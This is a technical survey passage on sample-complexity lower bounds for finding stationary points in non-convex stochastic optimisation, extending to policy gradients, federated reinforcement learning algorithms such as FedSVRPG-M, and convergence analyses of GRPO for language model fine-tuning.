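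An algorithm needs about 1/p queries to discover each coordinate, so the required number of queries rises from order LΔ/ε² to order LΔσ²/ε⁴, which matches stochastic gradient descent. Evaluating the same sample at several points does not help, because an uninformative draw does not reveal the coordinate at any of them. Exact function values do not help either, because the bound holds even though the oracle in the proof returns them.

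For Δ = L = σ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the chain has 137 coordinates and each takes about 470 queries to appear, for a total of about 65,000. The simple upper bound for stochastic gradient descent is 8 trillion. The two bounds have the same exponent in ε, but their constants differ by a factor of about 120 million. The proof needs a chain of at least three coordinates, so in this example it applies only when ε is below about 0.007 and gives no lower bound for the earlier targets of 0.1 and 0.01.

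For convex functions, the number of samples needed to estimate a gradient is added to the number of steps instead of multiplying it. Arjevani and colleagues cite a result of Foster and co-authors that the optimal number of samples is then of order √(LΔ)/ε + σ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With all constants equal to one and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 samples, compared with 100 million in the non-convex case. On the non-convex chain, each new coordinate requires a new round of estimation because samples from earlier rounds contain no information about it. The faster convex rate requires an algorithm other than stochastic gradient descent, which Drori and Shamir proved cannot improve on ε^{-4} even on convex functions.

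### Mean-squared smoothness

The noisy chain violates mean-squared smoothness. The oracle stops adding noise to a coordinate once its size passes ¼, so the same sample can give very different estimates at two points on either side of that threshold. Arjevani and colleagues replace the threshold with a smooth transition between ¼ and ½. The smoothed estimate satisfies the condition, but with a large constant L̄. With probability p, an entry of the estimate is multiplied by 1/p, and so is the change in that entry between points. The mean square of the change is therefore of order p·(1/p)² = 1/p, which makes L̄ of order L/√p, or Lσ/ε.

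If L̄ has to stay fixed as ε shrinks, the function itself must become smoother, with L of order L̄ε/σ. Substituting this into LΔσ²/ε⁴ gives

L̄Δσ/ε³,

which is the leading term for SPIDER and similar methods. The chain is now shorter, with a length of order L̄Δ/(σε), but the waiting time for each coordinate is still of order σ²/ε².

This hard case lies at the threshold found earlier, where ε is of order σL/L̄ and variance reduction needs the same number of samples as stochastic gradient descent, up to constants. Variance reduction can improve more on stochastic gradient descent for functions whose L is closer to L̄, but the worst case over the whole class still requires on the order of ε^{-3} samples.

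The matching algorithms evaluate each sample at two points. Arjevani and colleagues left open whether mean-squared smoothness can also improve on ε^{-4} when an algorithm may evaluate each sample only once.

### Why the hard functions are so large

The proofs need a large number of variables because other algorithms are faster in low dimensions. Carmon and colleagues cite a grid search by Vavasis that finds an ε-FOSP of a smooth function with about max{2^d, ε^{-2d/(d+2)}} exact evaluations. For two variables this is of order 1/ε, or 100 evaluations at ε = 0.01 if we ignore constants, compared with 10,000 for a method of order ε^{-2}. The exponent 2d/(d + 2) approaches 2 as d grows, but by then 2^d is impractically large. A lower bound of order ε^{-2} for all algorithms is therefore possible only if d increases as ε shrinks. For gradient descent, however, two variables are enough, since Cartis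 and co-authors constructed functions of two variables on which it takes ε^{-2} steps.

With noise, the chain for zero-respecting algorithms needs on the order of LΔ/ε² dimensions. Extending the bound to all randomised algorithms requires roughly (LΔ/ε²)²/p dimensions, which grows like ε^{-6}. Under mean-squared smoothness, the dimension required for randomised algorithms grows like ε^{-4}.

The bounds for noisy gradients also assume an effectively unlimited supply of different samples. When training on a fixed dataset, an algorithm can choose which example to use, so it could look for an informative one and reuse it. Arjevani and colleagues extend the ε^{-4} bound to this case, for zero-respecting algorithms, by giving every coordinate its own random bit, so that an example that reveals one coordinate is unlikely to reveal the next. But their construction requires (1/p)^T examples, which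 is more than 10^{300} for the chain of 137 coordinates above. With n examples, gradient descent can compute the exact gradient at every step, so it needs 2nLΔ/ε² single-example gradients. This is of lower order than LΔσ²/ε⁴ when n is much smaller than σ²/ε².

### Smoother functions

Stronger smoothness assumptions make the links of the chain longer. Suppose the gradient has size ε and varies over a length λ. The second derivative is then of order ε/λ and the third of order ε/λ². If the second derivative is at most L, λ must be at least of order ε/L, so each link uses up at least order ελ = ε²/L of the gap Δ, as before. If the Hessian has Lipschitz constant L_2, λ must be at least of order √(ε/L_2), and each link uses up at least order ε^{3/2}/√L_2. The chain can then have only about Δ√L_2/ε^{3/2} links.

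Carmon and colleagues prove the general version of this bound. If the p-th derivatives are Lipschitz, an algorithm that receives all derivatives exactly still needs on the order of ε^{-(p+1)/p} queries. Known methods achieve this rate.

Algorithms that receive only gradients do somewhat worse. With a Lipschitz Hessian, the best of them need on the order of ε^{-7/4} gradients, but for years the best lower bound was ε^{-12/7}. At ε = 0.01, these are about 3,160 and 2,680. Zhou (2026), in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, closed the gap for deterministic algorithms in June by proving a lower bound of ε^{-7/4}, using a construction found with the help of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The construction replaces each coordinate of the chain with a block of coordinates. The signal from the previous block enters at one end, and the non-convex term depends on a coordinate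 further along, so gradients carry the signal across the block only one coordinate at a time. An exact Hessian would reveal all the connections within a block at once.

Zhou also proves a bound of ε^{-5/3} for Lipschitz third derivatives, which matches known algorithms up to a logarithmic factor. The bound stays at ε^{-5/3} for every higher finite order of smoothness. In October 2026, *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* extended the ε^{-7/4} bound to randomised algorithms, using functions whose number of variables is of order ε^{-5}. A month later, He and Jiang (2026) showed in *Gradient Descent Achieves $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon^{-7/4})$ Convergence* that gradient descent attains this bound with a suitable sequence of step sizes.

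For noisy gradients, Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, hide each link of the longer-scaled chain behind noise. With a Lipschitz Hessian, ε^{-3/2} links and a waiting time of σ²/ε² per link give a lower bound of order

Δ√L_2·σ²/ε^{7/2}.

Cutkosky and Mehta's normalised momentum with extrapolation attains this exponent without evaluating any sample twice. It uses fewer samples than the ε^{-15/4} obtained by multiplying ε^{-7/4} exact gradient steps by ε^{-2} samples per step. Multiplying steps by samples per step therefore doesn't give the right sample count in general, although it does for functions that are only L-smooth.

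| Lipschitz condition | Exact gradients | Exact derivatives up to the same order | Noisy gradients, one per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ε^{-2} | ε^{-2} | ε^{-4} |
| Hessian | ε^{-7/4} | ε^{-3/2} | ε^{-7/2} |
| Third derivative | ε^{-5/3} | ε^{-4/3} | at least ε^{-10/3} |

With noise, no amount of smoothness reduces the exponent below 3. As p grows, λ approaches a fixed length and each link uses up a gap of order ε, so there are about 1/ε links and the total is of order ε^{-3} samples. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues prove that this limit holds even if the oracle also returns noisy estimates of the higher derivatives. Noisy Hessian-vector products are enough to reach it, and HAPG and SHARP use them in reinforcement learning. Under mean-squared smoothness, an algorithm that can evaluate each sample at two points already attains ε^{-3}, so higher derivatives cannot improve its exponent.

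### Noise that grows with distance

All the stochastic bounds above assume a fixed limit σ² on the variance. Fazla, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance*, let it grow with the squared distance from the starting point x_0:

E‖g(x, z) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ B²‖x − x_0‖² + b².

They prove that the number of samples is then at least of order

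B²LΔ³/ε⁶ + b²LΔ/ε⁴.

On the hard function, the algorithm must travel along one extra coordinate before it reaches the chain. Along this coordinate, f falls with a slope of order ε, so the algorithm can cover a distance of order Δ/ε while using at most a fixed share of the gap. The chain becomes active only at the far end, where the variance can be as large as B²Δ²/ε². Substituting this value for σ² in LΔσ²/ε⁴ gives the new first term. With Δ = L = b = 1, B = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the distance is about 100 and the noise there has a standard deviation of about 10. The first term is then 10^{10}, and the second is 10^8.

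Under mean-squared smoothness, the same substitution of BΔ/ε for σ turns L̄Δσ/ε³ into BL̄Δ²/ε⁴, so the exponent of 1/ε rises from 3 to 4. A second term, B²Δ²/ε⁴, is the number of samples needed to estimate a single gradient to within ε at that distance. Fazla and colleagues show that a method which pulls the iterates towards a periodically updated reference point attains both exponents.

Even with unbounded variance, stochastic gradient descent needs only ε^{-4} samples under Khaled and Richtárik's expected smoothness condition. That condition allows large noise only where f or its gradient is large, whereas in Fazla and colleagues' construction the noise increases as f falls. The ε^{-6} bound does not apply to policy gradients with bounded rewards and a bounded mean squared score, because their variance is bounded uniformly over all policies.

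### Whether the limits apply to policy optimisation

Papers on policy gradients often describe ε^{-3} as optimal and cite Arjevani and colleagues, but their theorem is about a different problem. Its hard functions need not be the expected return of any policy in a Markov decision process. An agent also observes states, actions and rewards, so, as Cesani and colleagues point out, it can use importance weights to evaluate gradients at several policies from the same trajectories.

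A simple case shows how much the extra information can reduce the number of trials. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Trying each action 2,500 times gives both average rewards with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.01. Because the agent has the formula for its own softmax policy, it can then compute the gradient for every θ with an average error below 0.01 and find a nearly stationary policy without further trials. The total is 5,000 trials, which for ε = 0.01 is of order ε^{-2}, not ε^{-3} or ε^{-4}. This approach needs more trials when there are more states and actions, so it is impractical in the large problems for which people use policy gradients. But a lower bound for reinforcement learning must also hold for methods like this one, which a lower bound for gradient oracles does not cover.

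Paczolay and colleagues prove lower bounds in a model that removes the extra information. The learner chooses the policy parameters θ, and the policy runs for one episode. The learner then receives the rewards and scores, but not the states, actions or action probabilities. The rewards may depend directly on θ.

In this model, any stochastic optimisation problem can be turned into a policy problem. Let F(θ) be the average of f(θ, Z) over a random Z, where F is the function to maximise. An episode has two steps that matter:

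1. The environment draws Z, and the policy draws an action from a normal distribution with mean f(θ, Z) and variance 1. The reward is the action minus this mean, a standard normal variable ξ. The score is ξ∇f(θ, Z).
2. Whatever the agent does next, it receives F(θ)/γ.

The first reward averages zero and the second has a discounted value of F(θ), so the expected return is F(θ). The learner obtains one stochastic gradient of F, ∇f(θ, Z), by dividing the first score by the first reward. The only other useful information in the episode is the value F(θ), which the oracle of Arjevani and colleagues also returns. An algorithm that found stationary policies with fewer episodes would therefore also solve the original optimisation problem with fewer samples.

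Replacing F with the noisy chain gives a lower bound of order ε^{-4} when each call runs a single policy. The bound is of order ε^{-3} if a call can run two policies with the same Z and ξ, and the resulting gradient estimates satisfy mean-squared smoothness. Vanilla policy gradient attains the first rate and DEF-PG attains the second, under the corresponding conditions on the estimates.

The construction depends on both departures from ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinarily, the agent knows the formula for its policy, which here contains f. If the agent could also observe Z, it could calculate f(θ, Z) for every θ without discovering the chain one coordinate at a time. The reward F(θ)/γ is also unusual, because in a Markov decision process θ can influence the rewards only through the actions, whereas here the actions do not affect the expected return. The rewards and scores are also unbounded,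 so the construction does not satisfy the assumptions under which DEF-PG provably needs only ε^{-3} trajectories.

Paczolay and colleagues regard the matching rates as evidence that ε^{-3} is optimal for policy gradients. The bounds apply only to proofs that use nothing beyond the smoothness of the return and the stated properties of the gradient estimates. A proof that improves on ε^{-3} would have to use something else, such as the observed states and actions or the fact that rewards depend on θ only through behaviour.

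The minimum number of samples needed in the standard setting, with visible states and actions and a fixed reward function, appears to be unknown as of early December 2026. The closest result is the ε^{-2} lower bound of Cesani and colleagues for finding a near-optimal policy. It holds for ordinary Markov decision processes, including ones where the distance from the optimal return is at most a constant times the gradient norm. In those problems an ε-FOSP is also near-optimal, so finding one takes at least order ε^{-2} trajectories. The best exponent for stationary policies under DEF-PG's assumptions therefore lies between 2 and 3. The best dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is also unknown.

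## Stationary points when several agents learn in different environments

In federated reinforcement learning, several agents train a common policy without sharing their trajectories. Each agent updates a copy of the policy in its own environment and periodically sends the change in its parameters to a server, which combines the changes. The environments may differ, and Wang and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars on city streets, country roads and highways. The changes that the agents send still depend on their trajectories, so keeping the trajectories local does not by itself provide a formal privacy guarantee such as differential privacy.

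### The average return as the objective

Let J_i(θ) be the expected return of the policy in the environment of agent i. The N agents maximise the average

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i J_i(θ).

The agents' environments have the same states and actions, but their rewards, transition probabilities and starting states may differ. At an ε-FOSP of J, the gradients of the individual returns can be large, as long as they nearly cancel.

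Gradient domination is the property usually used to infer a near-optimal return from a small gradient. J may not have this property even if every J_i does, so Wang and colleagues aim for stationarity.

For example, suppose an agent receives reward 1 for every step it spends in a start state, and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, action A keeps the agent there and action B ends the rewards. In the second, the actions are swapped. If a softmax policy chooses A with probability p, the two returns are 1/(1 − 0.9p) and 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)). Either agent alone would have a nonzero gradient towards its better action for every p strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 1/2 the two gradients cancel, but the average return there is 1.82, the lowest for any p. Always choosing A gives returns of 10 and 1, or 5.5 on average.

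The failure depends on the environments having different transitions. Zhu, Heath and Mitra (2024), in *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the environments differ only in their rewards, J is the return in a single Markov decision process with the averaged reward. Gradient domination in that process then makes every stationary point of J a global maximum.

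A single agent always has a deterministic optimal policy. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, prove that when transitions differ between environments, the best shared policy may have to choose at random, and a policy with memory can do better still. A variant of the example shows both effects. Suppose the agent must now leave the start state to reach one that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Action A leaves in the first environment and B in the second, and the other action wastes a step. Leaving immediately gives a return of 9. Always choosing A gives an average of 4.5, while choosing each action with probability 1/2 gives 8.18. An agent that tries A first and switches to B if it is still in the start state gets 9 in one environment and 8.1 in the other, or 8.55 on average.

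### How FedSVRPG-M works

Wang and colleagues' main algorithm, FedSVRPG-M, adapts the STORM update to this setting. At the start of round r, the agents know the current global policy θ_r, the previous one θ_{r−1}, and a vector u_r that estimates ∇J(θ_{r−1}). The round then has five steps:

1. Each agent copies θ_r as its local policy.
2. Agent i runs its local policy θ for one trajectory τ and computes the direction u = βg_i(θ, τ) + (1 − β)[u_r + g_i(θ, τ) − ω·g_i(θ_{r−1}, τ)].
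3. It moves its local policy by ηu, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made K local updates.
4. It sends its total displacement to the server.
5. The server averages the displacements and divides by ηK. The result, u_{r+1}, is the average of all NK local directions. The new global policy is θ_{r+1} = θ_r + λu_{r+1}.

The momentum weight β corresponds to a in STORM, and ω is the importance weight from the local policy to θ_{r−1}. Unlike STORM-PG, FedSVRPG-M always compares the local policy with the previous global policy, because u_r estimates the gradient there.

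The algorithm has two step sizes. The server's λ determines how fast the global policy moves, while η determines only how far the local policies move from it. If η is close to zero, all the local policies stay near θ_r, and the round amounts to one STORM step with a batch of K trajectories from each environment. That batch represents every environment equally, however much the environments differ.

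A second algorithm, FedHAPG-M, replaces the weighted difference with HAPG's estimate from second derivatives. The trajectory for that estimate comes from a policy between θ_{r−1} and the local one. FedHAPG-M reuses this trajectory for the term βg_i, so that term still needs an importance weight.

### The guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove that, after R rounds with suitable step sizes,

(1/R) Σ_{r=0}^{R−1} E‖∇J(θ_r)‖² ≤ c·[(L̄Δσ/(NKR))^{2/3} + L̄Δ/R],

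where c is a numerical constant and L̄ combines the smoothness of the returns with bounds on the gradient estimates and the weights. The first term does have the power 2/3, and it depends on the total number of trajectories, NKR. In the proof it comes from balancing a progress term, L̄Δ/(R√(βNK)), against a noise term, βσ²/(NK). The two are equal at β = (NKL̄²Δ²/(σ⁴R²))^{1/3}, and each is then exactly (L̄Δσ/(NKR))^{2/3}.

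The resulting complexity, quoted earlier as ε^{-3/2}/N, is ε^{-3}/N trajectories per agent in the norm convention. Together the agents need as many trajectories as a single agent would, so each collects 1/N of them, which is called a linear speed-up. FedPG-BR, an earlier variance-reduced method for identical environments, has a bound that falls only as N^{-2/3}, so eight agents reduce the work per agent by a factor of four. It also requires the server to have its own environment.

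The second term in the theorem limits the speed-up. However many agents take part, the bound requires on the order of L̄Δ/ε² rounds. With that many rounds, about σ/(Nε) local updates per round are enough. If all constants equal one and ε = 0.01, there are 10,000 rounds, and each of ten agents needs ten local updates per round, while each of 100 agents needs one. Adding agents beyond 100 doesn't reduce the number of trajectories each must collect.

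The theorem requires a uniform bound on the scores and a single bound W on the variance of the importance weights for every pair of policies. As shown earlier, Gaussian policies satisfy neither condition, although Wang and colleagues write that these assumptions are easy to verify for them.

### Where the error floor goes

Several earlier federated methods converge only to within a fixed error that depends on how much the environments differ. For example, suppose two agents have the objectives −(θ − 1)²/2 and −3(θ + 1)²/2, whose average is highest at θ = −0.5. In each round, both agents take ten exact gradient steps with η = 0.1, and the server averages the resulting parameters. The averaged parameter converges to about −0.20, where the agents' displacements cancel but the gradient of the average objective has norm 0.61. The second agent almost reaches its own optimum within a round, so its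 steeper slope has less influence on the average than it should.

Wang and colleagues say that momentum removes this error. Momentum does reduce each environment's influence within a round. If the global policy has barely moved, an agent's first local direction is on average about (1 − β)u_r + β∇J_i(θ_r), so its own gradient has a weight of only β. In the example with 10,000 rounds, β is about 0.01.

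However, u_r retains errors for about 1/β rounds, so the small errors add up to an error floor as large as the original one. With exact gradients, η = 0.1 and ten local steps, the only fixed point of FedSVRPG-M in the two-agent example is still −0.20 for every β above zero.

The floor disappears because the theorem requires η to be small. The permitted η depends on the size of the agents' gradients at the start and, for long runs, shrinks as R^{-1/3}. In the two-agent example, η = 0.001 reduces the gradient norm at the resting point to 0.007. The local step size is constant within a run, as the paper emphasises, but longer runs need a smaller step size.

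Small local steps slow down plain averaging but not FedSVRPG-M, because its server divides the averaged update by ηK and then applies its own step size. A descent lemma by Labbi and colleagues implies that, with plain averaging, differences between environments add a term of order (ηKLζ)² to the average squared gradient norm, where ζ bounds the distance between ∇J_i and ∇J. Bringing this term below ε² requires ηK to be of order ε, which raises the number of rounds from order ε^{-2} to order ε^{-3}.

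Fast-FedPG, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, corrects the drift directly. At the start of each round, every agent estimates its gradient at θ_r, and the server broadcasts the average of these estimates. At a local policy θ, agent i then moves along

ĝ_i(θ) − ĝ_i(θ_r) + ĝ(θ_r),

where ĝ_i is its own estimate and ĝ the average. At the first local step with exact gradients, the agent's own gradient cancels and only ∇J(θ_r) remains. In the two-agent example, both agents stay at −0.5 if they start there, whatever η is. Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither exact convergence nor a linear speed-up requires momentum. What momentum adds in FedSVRPG-M is the better exponent.

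### Experiments with FedSVRPG-M

Wang and colleagues first trained 20 agents in random environments with five states and five actions. They mixed a common set of transition probabilities with a separate random set for each agent, and varied the proportions.

| | Identical transitions | Fully separate transitions |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 8.01 | 7.98 |
| β = 1 (no momentum) | 6.97 | 6.94 |

Momentum raised the average return by about 15%, even when the transitions were identical. The differences between environments had little effect on either method, so this test provides little evidence about the error floor.

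The next tests used neural networks, five agents and different starting states. On Cartpole and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the best setting of each algorithm outperformed the version without momentum. The best β varied between 0.2 and 0.8, so it needed tuning. Some gains were small. FedHAPG-M's best final reward was 86.6 on Cartpole and 301.6 on a walking task, compared with 85.9 and 299.7 for the baseline. The reported spread was more than 11 for both methods on Cartpole and 28 for FedHAPG-M on the walking task. With β = 0.2, FedHAPG-M reached only 131 on the walking task.

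In a separate test on Cartpole, FedSVRPG-M and FedHAPG-M earned higher rewards with eight agents than with four or five. This is consistent with a speed-up, but it doesn't test whether the speed-up is linear.

### Other algorithms

The table compares the guarantees in the norm convention, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. AFedPG does not work in rounds, so its entry is the number of communications that count towards its running time.

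| Algorithm | Environments | Trajectories per agent | Rounds of communication | Bound on weight variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSVRPG-M | May differ | ε^{-3}/N | ε^{-2} | Required |
| MFPO | Identical | ε^{-3}/N | ε^{-2} | Required |
| Fast-FedPG | May differ | ε^{-4}/N | At least ε^{-3} | Not needed |
| AFedPG | Identical | ε^{-3.5}/N | ε^{-3} to ε^{-3.5} | Not needed |
| Malenia NIGT | May differ | ε^{-3.5}/N | ε^{-2} | Not needed |

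*Momentum-Based Federated Reinforcement Learning with Interaction and Communication Efficiency* (Yue, Hua and colleagues, 2024) introduces MFPO, which also uses recursive momentum but compares consecutive local policies. The server averages the agents' directions as well as their parameters, then takes an extra step along the average direction. Under the theorem, larger batches can replace local updates. With ten agents, ε = 0.01 and all constants equal to one, each agent can make ten local updates per round with one trajectory each, or one update with ten trajectories. Both choices take 10,000 rounds and 100,000 trajectories per agent, so in this theory local updates save no more communication than larger batches.

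Fast-FedPG's squared gradient norm shrinks at the rate (NKR)^{-1/2}, the same as stochastic gradient descent, but the method needs neither importance weights nor uniformly bounded scores. Its theorem requires R to be at least of order (NK)³. Reaching a gradient norm of ε requires NKR to be of order ε^{-4}, so the number of rounds R must be at least of order ε^{-3}, which is a million for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

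In all three of these algorithms, the server waits for the slowest agent in every round. Lan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Federated Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Updates*, avoid this wait with AFedPG, in which the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives. Suppose three agents take one second per trajectory and a fourth takes ten. In ten seconds, a synchronous method collects four trajectories, while an asynchronous method collects 31.

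A slow agent's gradient is out of date when it arrives because the global policy has since changed. AFedPG uses the extrapolation from N-PG-IGT, which needs no importance weights, and adjusts the length of the extrapolation to the delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes simulations with two to eight agents on four robot control tasks, in which AFedPG converged faster than synchronous methods.

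Tyurin, Spiridonov and Rudenko (2025), in *Asynchronous Policy Gradient Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, point out that AFedPG does not support different environments and communicates more than necessary. Their algorithm Malenia NIGT has the same ε^{-3.5} exponent but handles different environments and communicates only on the order of ε^{-2} times. If agent i takes h_i seconds per trajectory, the computing time is of order

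max_i h_i/ε² + h_mean/(Nε^{3.5}),

where h_mean is the average of the h_i. The slowest agent determines the first term, because every environment is part of the objective and the server needs data from all of them. The second term, which dominates for small ε, depends only on the average time.

For example, suppose nine agents take one second and a tenth takes ten seconds. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the total is about 2 million seconds, against 100 million for synchronous vanilla policy gradient. About a factor of five comes from not waiting for the slowest agent and a factor of ten from the better exponent. Like N-PG-IGT, the method requires the Hessian of the return to change at a limited rate.

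For identical environments, Tyurin and colleagues also prove a lower bound of ε^{-12/7} rounds for methods that use only gradient estimates. The older lower bound for exact gradients has the same exponent, but Zhou has since improved that bound. No one yet knows whether any method can use fewer than ε^{-2} rounds in the federated setting.

### Letting the policies differ

A shared policy can be a poor compromise when agents need opposite actions, as in the first example. Two papers from 2026 therefore study personalised policies. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (2026) analyses an actor-critic method, which learns to predict returns while it learns the policy. The leading term of its bound falls like 1/√(TK), where K is now the number of agents, so collaboration still gives a linear speed-up.

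*Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) studies the convergence of policy gradients for meta-learning. The agents share a starting policy, and each adapts it with its own gradient steps. With one step of size α, the objective is the average of J_i(θ + α∇J_i(θ)) over the agents. In the first example, p = 1/2 is the worst shared policy, but it can be a good starting point for adaptation because the first agent's gradient step moves it towards A and the second agent's moves it towards B.

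## Stationarity guarantees for reinforcement learning of language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This process fits the earlier framework if the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token and the trajectory is the whole answer. In fine-tuning by reward, a program or another model grades each finished answer, for example giving 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 otherwise. The expected return J(θ) is the average grade over prompts and answers, without discounting.

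### How GRPO computes an update

Most of the recent theory concerns GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model generates a group of G answers with rewards r_1, …, r_G. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it needs no memory for a critic.

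The model then takes several gradient steps with the same answers. Let w be the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

min{w·A_i, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A_i},

where clip moves w to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside. With c = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once w exceeds 1.2 in an answer with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 in one with a negative advantage. Many versions also subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

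### The group mean and the standard deviation

Subtracting the group mean shortens the expected update slightly but doesn't change its direction. In a group of G answers, the mean includes the answer's own reward, which cancels a share 1/G of the signal. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update is ((G − 1)/G)·∇p, where p is the probability of a correct answer to the prompt. With eight answers, the step is one eighth shorter. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) proves that for Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, the average squared gradient norm falls like T^{-1/2} after T updates, the same rate as stochastic gradient descent.

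*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) emphasises that dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. With a very large group, the expected update for one prompt is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, credit Davis and Recht with this result. For a single prompt, the division leaves the update's direction the same, but with several prompts it gives more weight to those that the model almost always or almost never solves.

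For example, suppose a model picks option A with probability q = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}) whenever it has to choose. The first prompt needs one choice, and A is correct. The second needs two choices, and the answer is wrong only if both are A. The average reward is (q + 1 − q²)/2, which is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals 0.625. The normalised update comes to rest where

1/√(q(1 − q)) = 2q/√(q²(1 − q²)),

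which gives q = 1/3 and an average reward of 0.611. The true gradient there is 1/27, or about 0.037. Normalised GRPO can therefore converge perfectly and still not find an ε-FOSP of J for any ε below 0.037.

Small groups weaken this effect. With G = 2 and rewards of 0 or 1, the expected normalised update is exactly ∇p, so the resting point stays at 1/2. With G = 8, it moves to about 0.44, where the average reward is 0.623. Larger groups reduce the noise but move the resting point further from the maximum of J. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that the expected update for a finite group, multiplied by the true standard deviation, differs from the ordinary policy gradient by a term of order 1/G.

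If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) points out that the group's contribution to the clipped objective then has zero gradient at every θ. When the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, all the answers have the same reward in 92% of groups of eight. A zero gradient during training is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached a stationary point.

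### Answers from an older model

After the first gradient step, the answers no longer come from the current model. The exact correction is the importance weight of the whole answer, the product of its token ratios. GRPO instead multiplies each token's score by only that token's ratio, ignoring the changed probabilities of the other tokens.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, its reward is 1 only if both are A, and an update raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6. The gradient of the expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.288. Without clipping or normalisation, estimating the new gradient from the old model's answers gives 0.24 on average with token ratios, and the correct 0.288 with the whole-answer ratio of 1.44. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) confirms that unclipped whole-answer ratios remove this bias, but adds that clipping or group statistics computed from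 old answers can bring some of it back.

Clipping has no effect at the first step, when all the ratios are 1, and a limited effect while the model stays close to the old one. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves that if the average KL divergence between the two models is at most κ, clipping is active with probability at most √(2κ)/c. For κ = 0.0002 and c = 0.2, this upper limit is 10%. The paper's convergence bound includes a corresponding term that depends on the KL divergence.

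In small simulations, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that clipping left the resting point of the exact update unchanged, even though it affected more than half of the samples early in training. With sampled answers, reusing each batch shifted the result. The largest error was 0.025 with four steps per batch and 0.074 with eight.

### Correcting the whole answer

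*On the Theory and Practice of GRPO* (Pang and Jin, 2025) proposes TIC-GRPO, which uses the whole-answer ratio and caps it at a constant c_+. If ρ is the uncapped ratio, then min(ρ, c_+)² ≤ c_+·ρ. Since ρ averages 1 over answers sampled from the old policy, the mean square of the capped weight is at most c_+. The proof therefore does not need the uniform bound on the variance of importance weights that most variance-reduced methods assume. The cap introduces a bias, but short steps keep it small.

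The analysis assumes that rewards are at most R_max in absolute value and that the score of each token changes by at most L_S times the distance the parameters move. Bounded variance then follows from the argument that gave expected smoothness for finite training sets. Since −log π_θ(a | s) is never negative, that argument limits the squared norm of the score to 2L_S·(−log π_θ(a | s)). The average of −log π_θ(a | s) over the next token is the entropy, which is at most ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the mean squared norm of the score is therefore at most about 24L_S.

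Let H be the maximum answer length, B the number of prompts per update and N the number of rounds, where the old model stays fixed within a round. With a suitable step size, Pang and Jin bound the average squared gradient norm of J by

6,144R_max²L_S·H/(N − 1) + 102(1 − 1/G)R_max²L_S·H·√((c_+/(N − 1))·(1/B + 32 ln V/G)).

Both terms vanish as N grows, and the second gives the familiar N^{-1/2} rate, or ε^{-4} in the norm convention. For a version of GRPO with token ratios and the same kind of cap, the bound has an extra factor H under the square root because the proof does not use the fact that scores at different steps are uncorrelated. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, this makes the second term about 32 times larger.

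Original GRPO also divides each answer's update by its length. In the simplest case, with one update per round, Pang and Jin's bound contains a term proportional to H times the variance of the answer length divided by its mean. Like the floor caused by bias in stochastic gradient descent, this term does not shrink with more rounds, more prompts or larger groups.

The TIC-GRPO guarantee is numerically very weak. Its assumptions imply that the squared gradient norm never exceeds R_max²L_S·H. Regardless of H and L_S, with c_+ = 1.2, 32 prompts per update, eight answers per prompt and 150,000 tokens, the bound drops below this trivial limit only after about 470,000 rounds. Pang and Jin's experiments run for about 140 rounds, using each of roughly 17,000 prompts once in batches of 128.

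The theorem also omits the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. It assumes that every update uses fresh answers from the old model, while the experiments reuse each answer four times. An early version of the paper had a bound of order ηK + 1/G for both algorithms, where K is the number of updates per round, and attributed the 1/G term to group normalisation.

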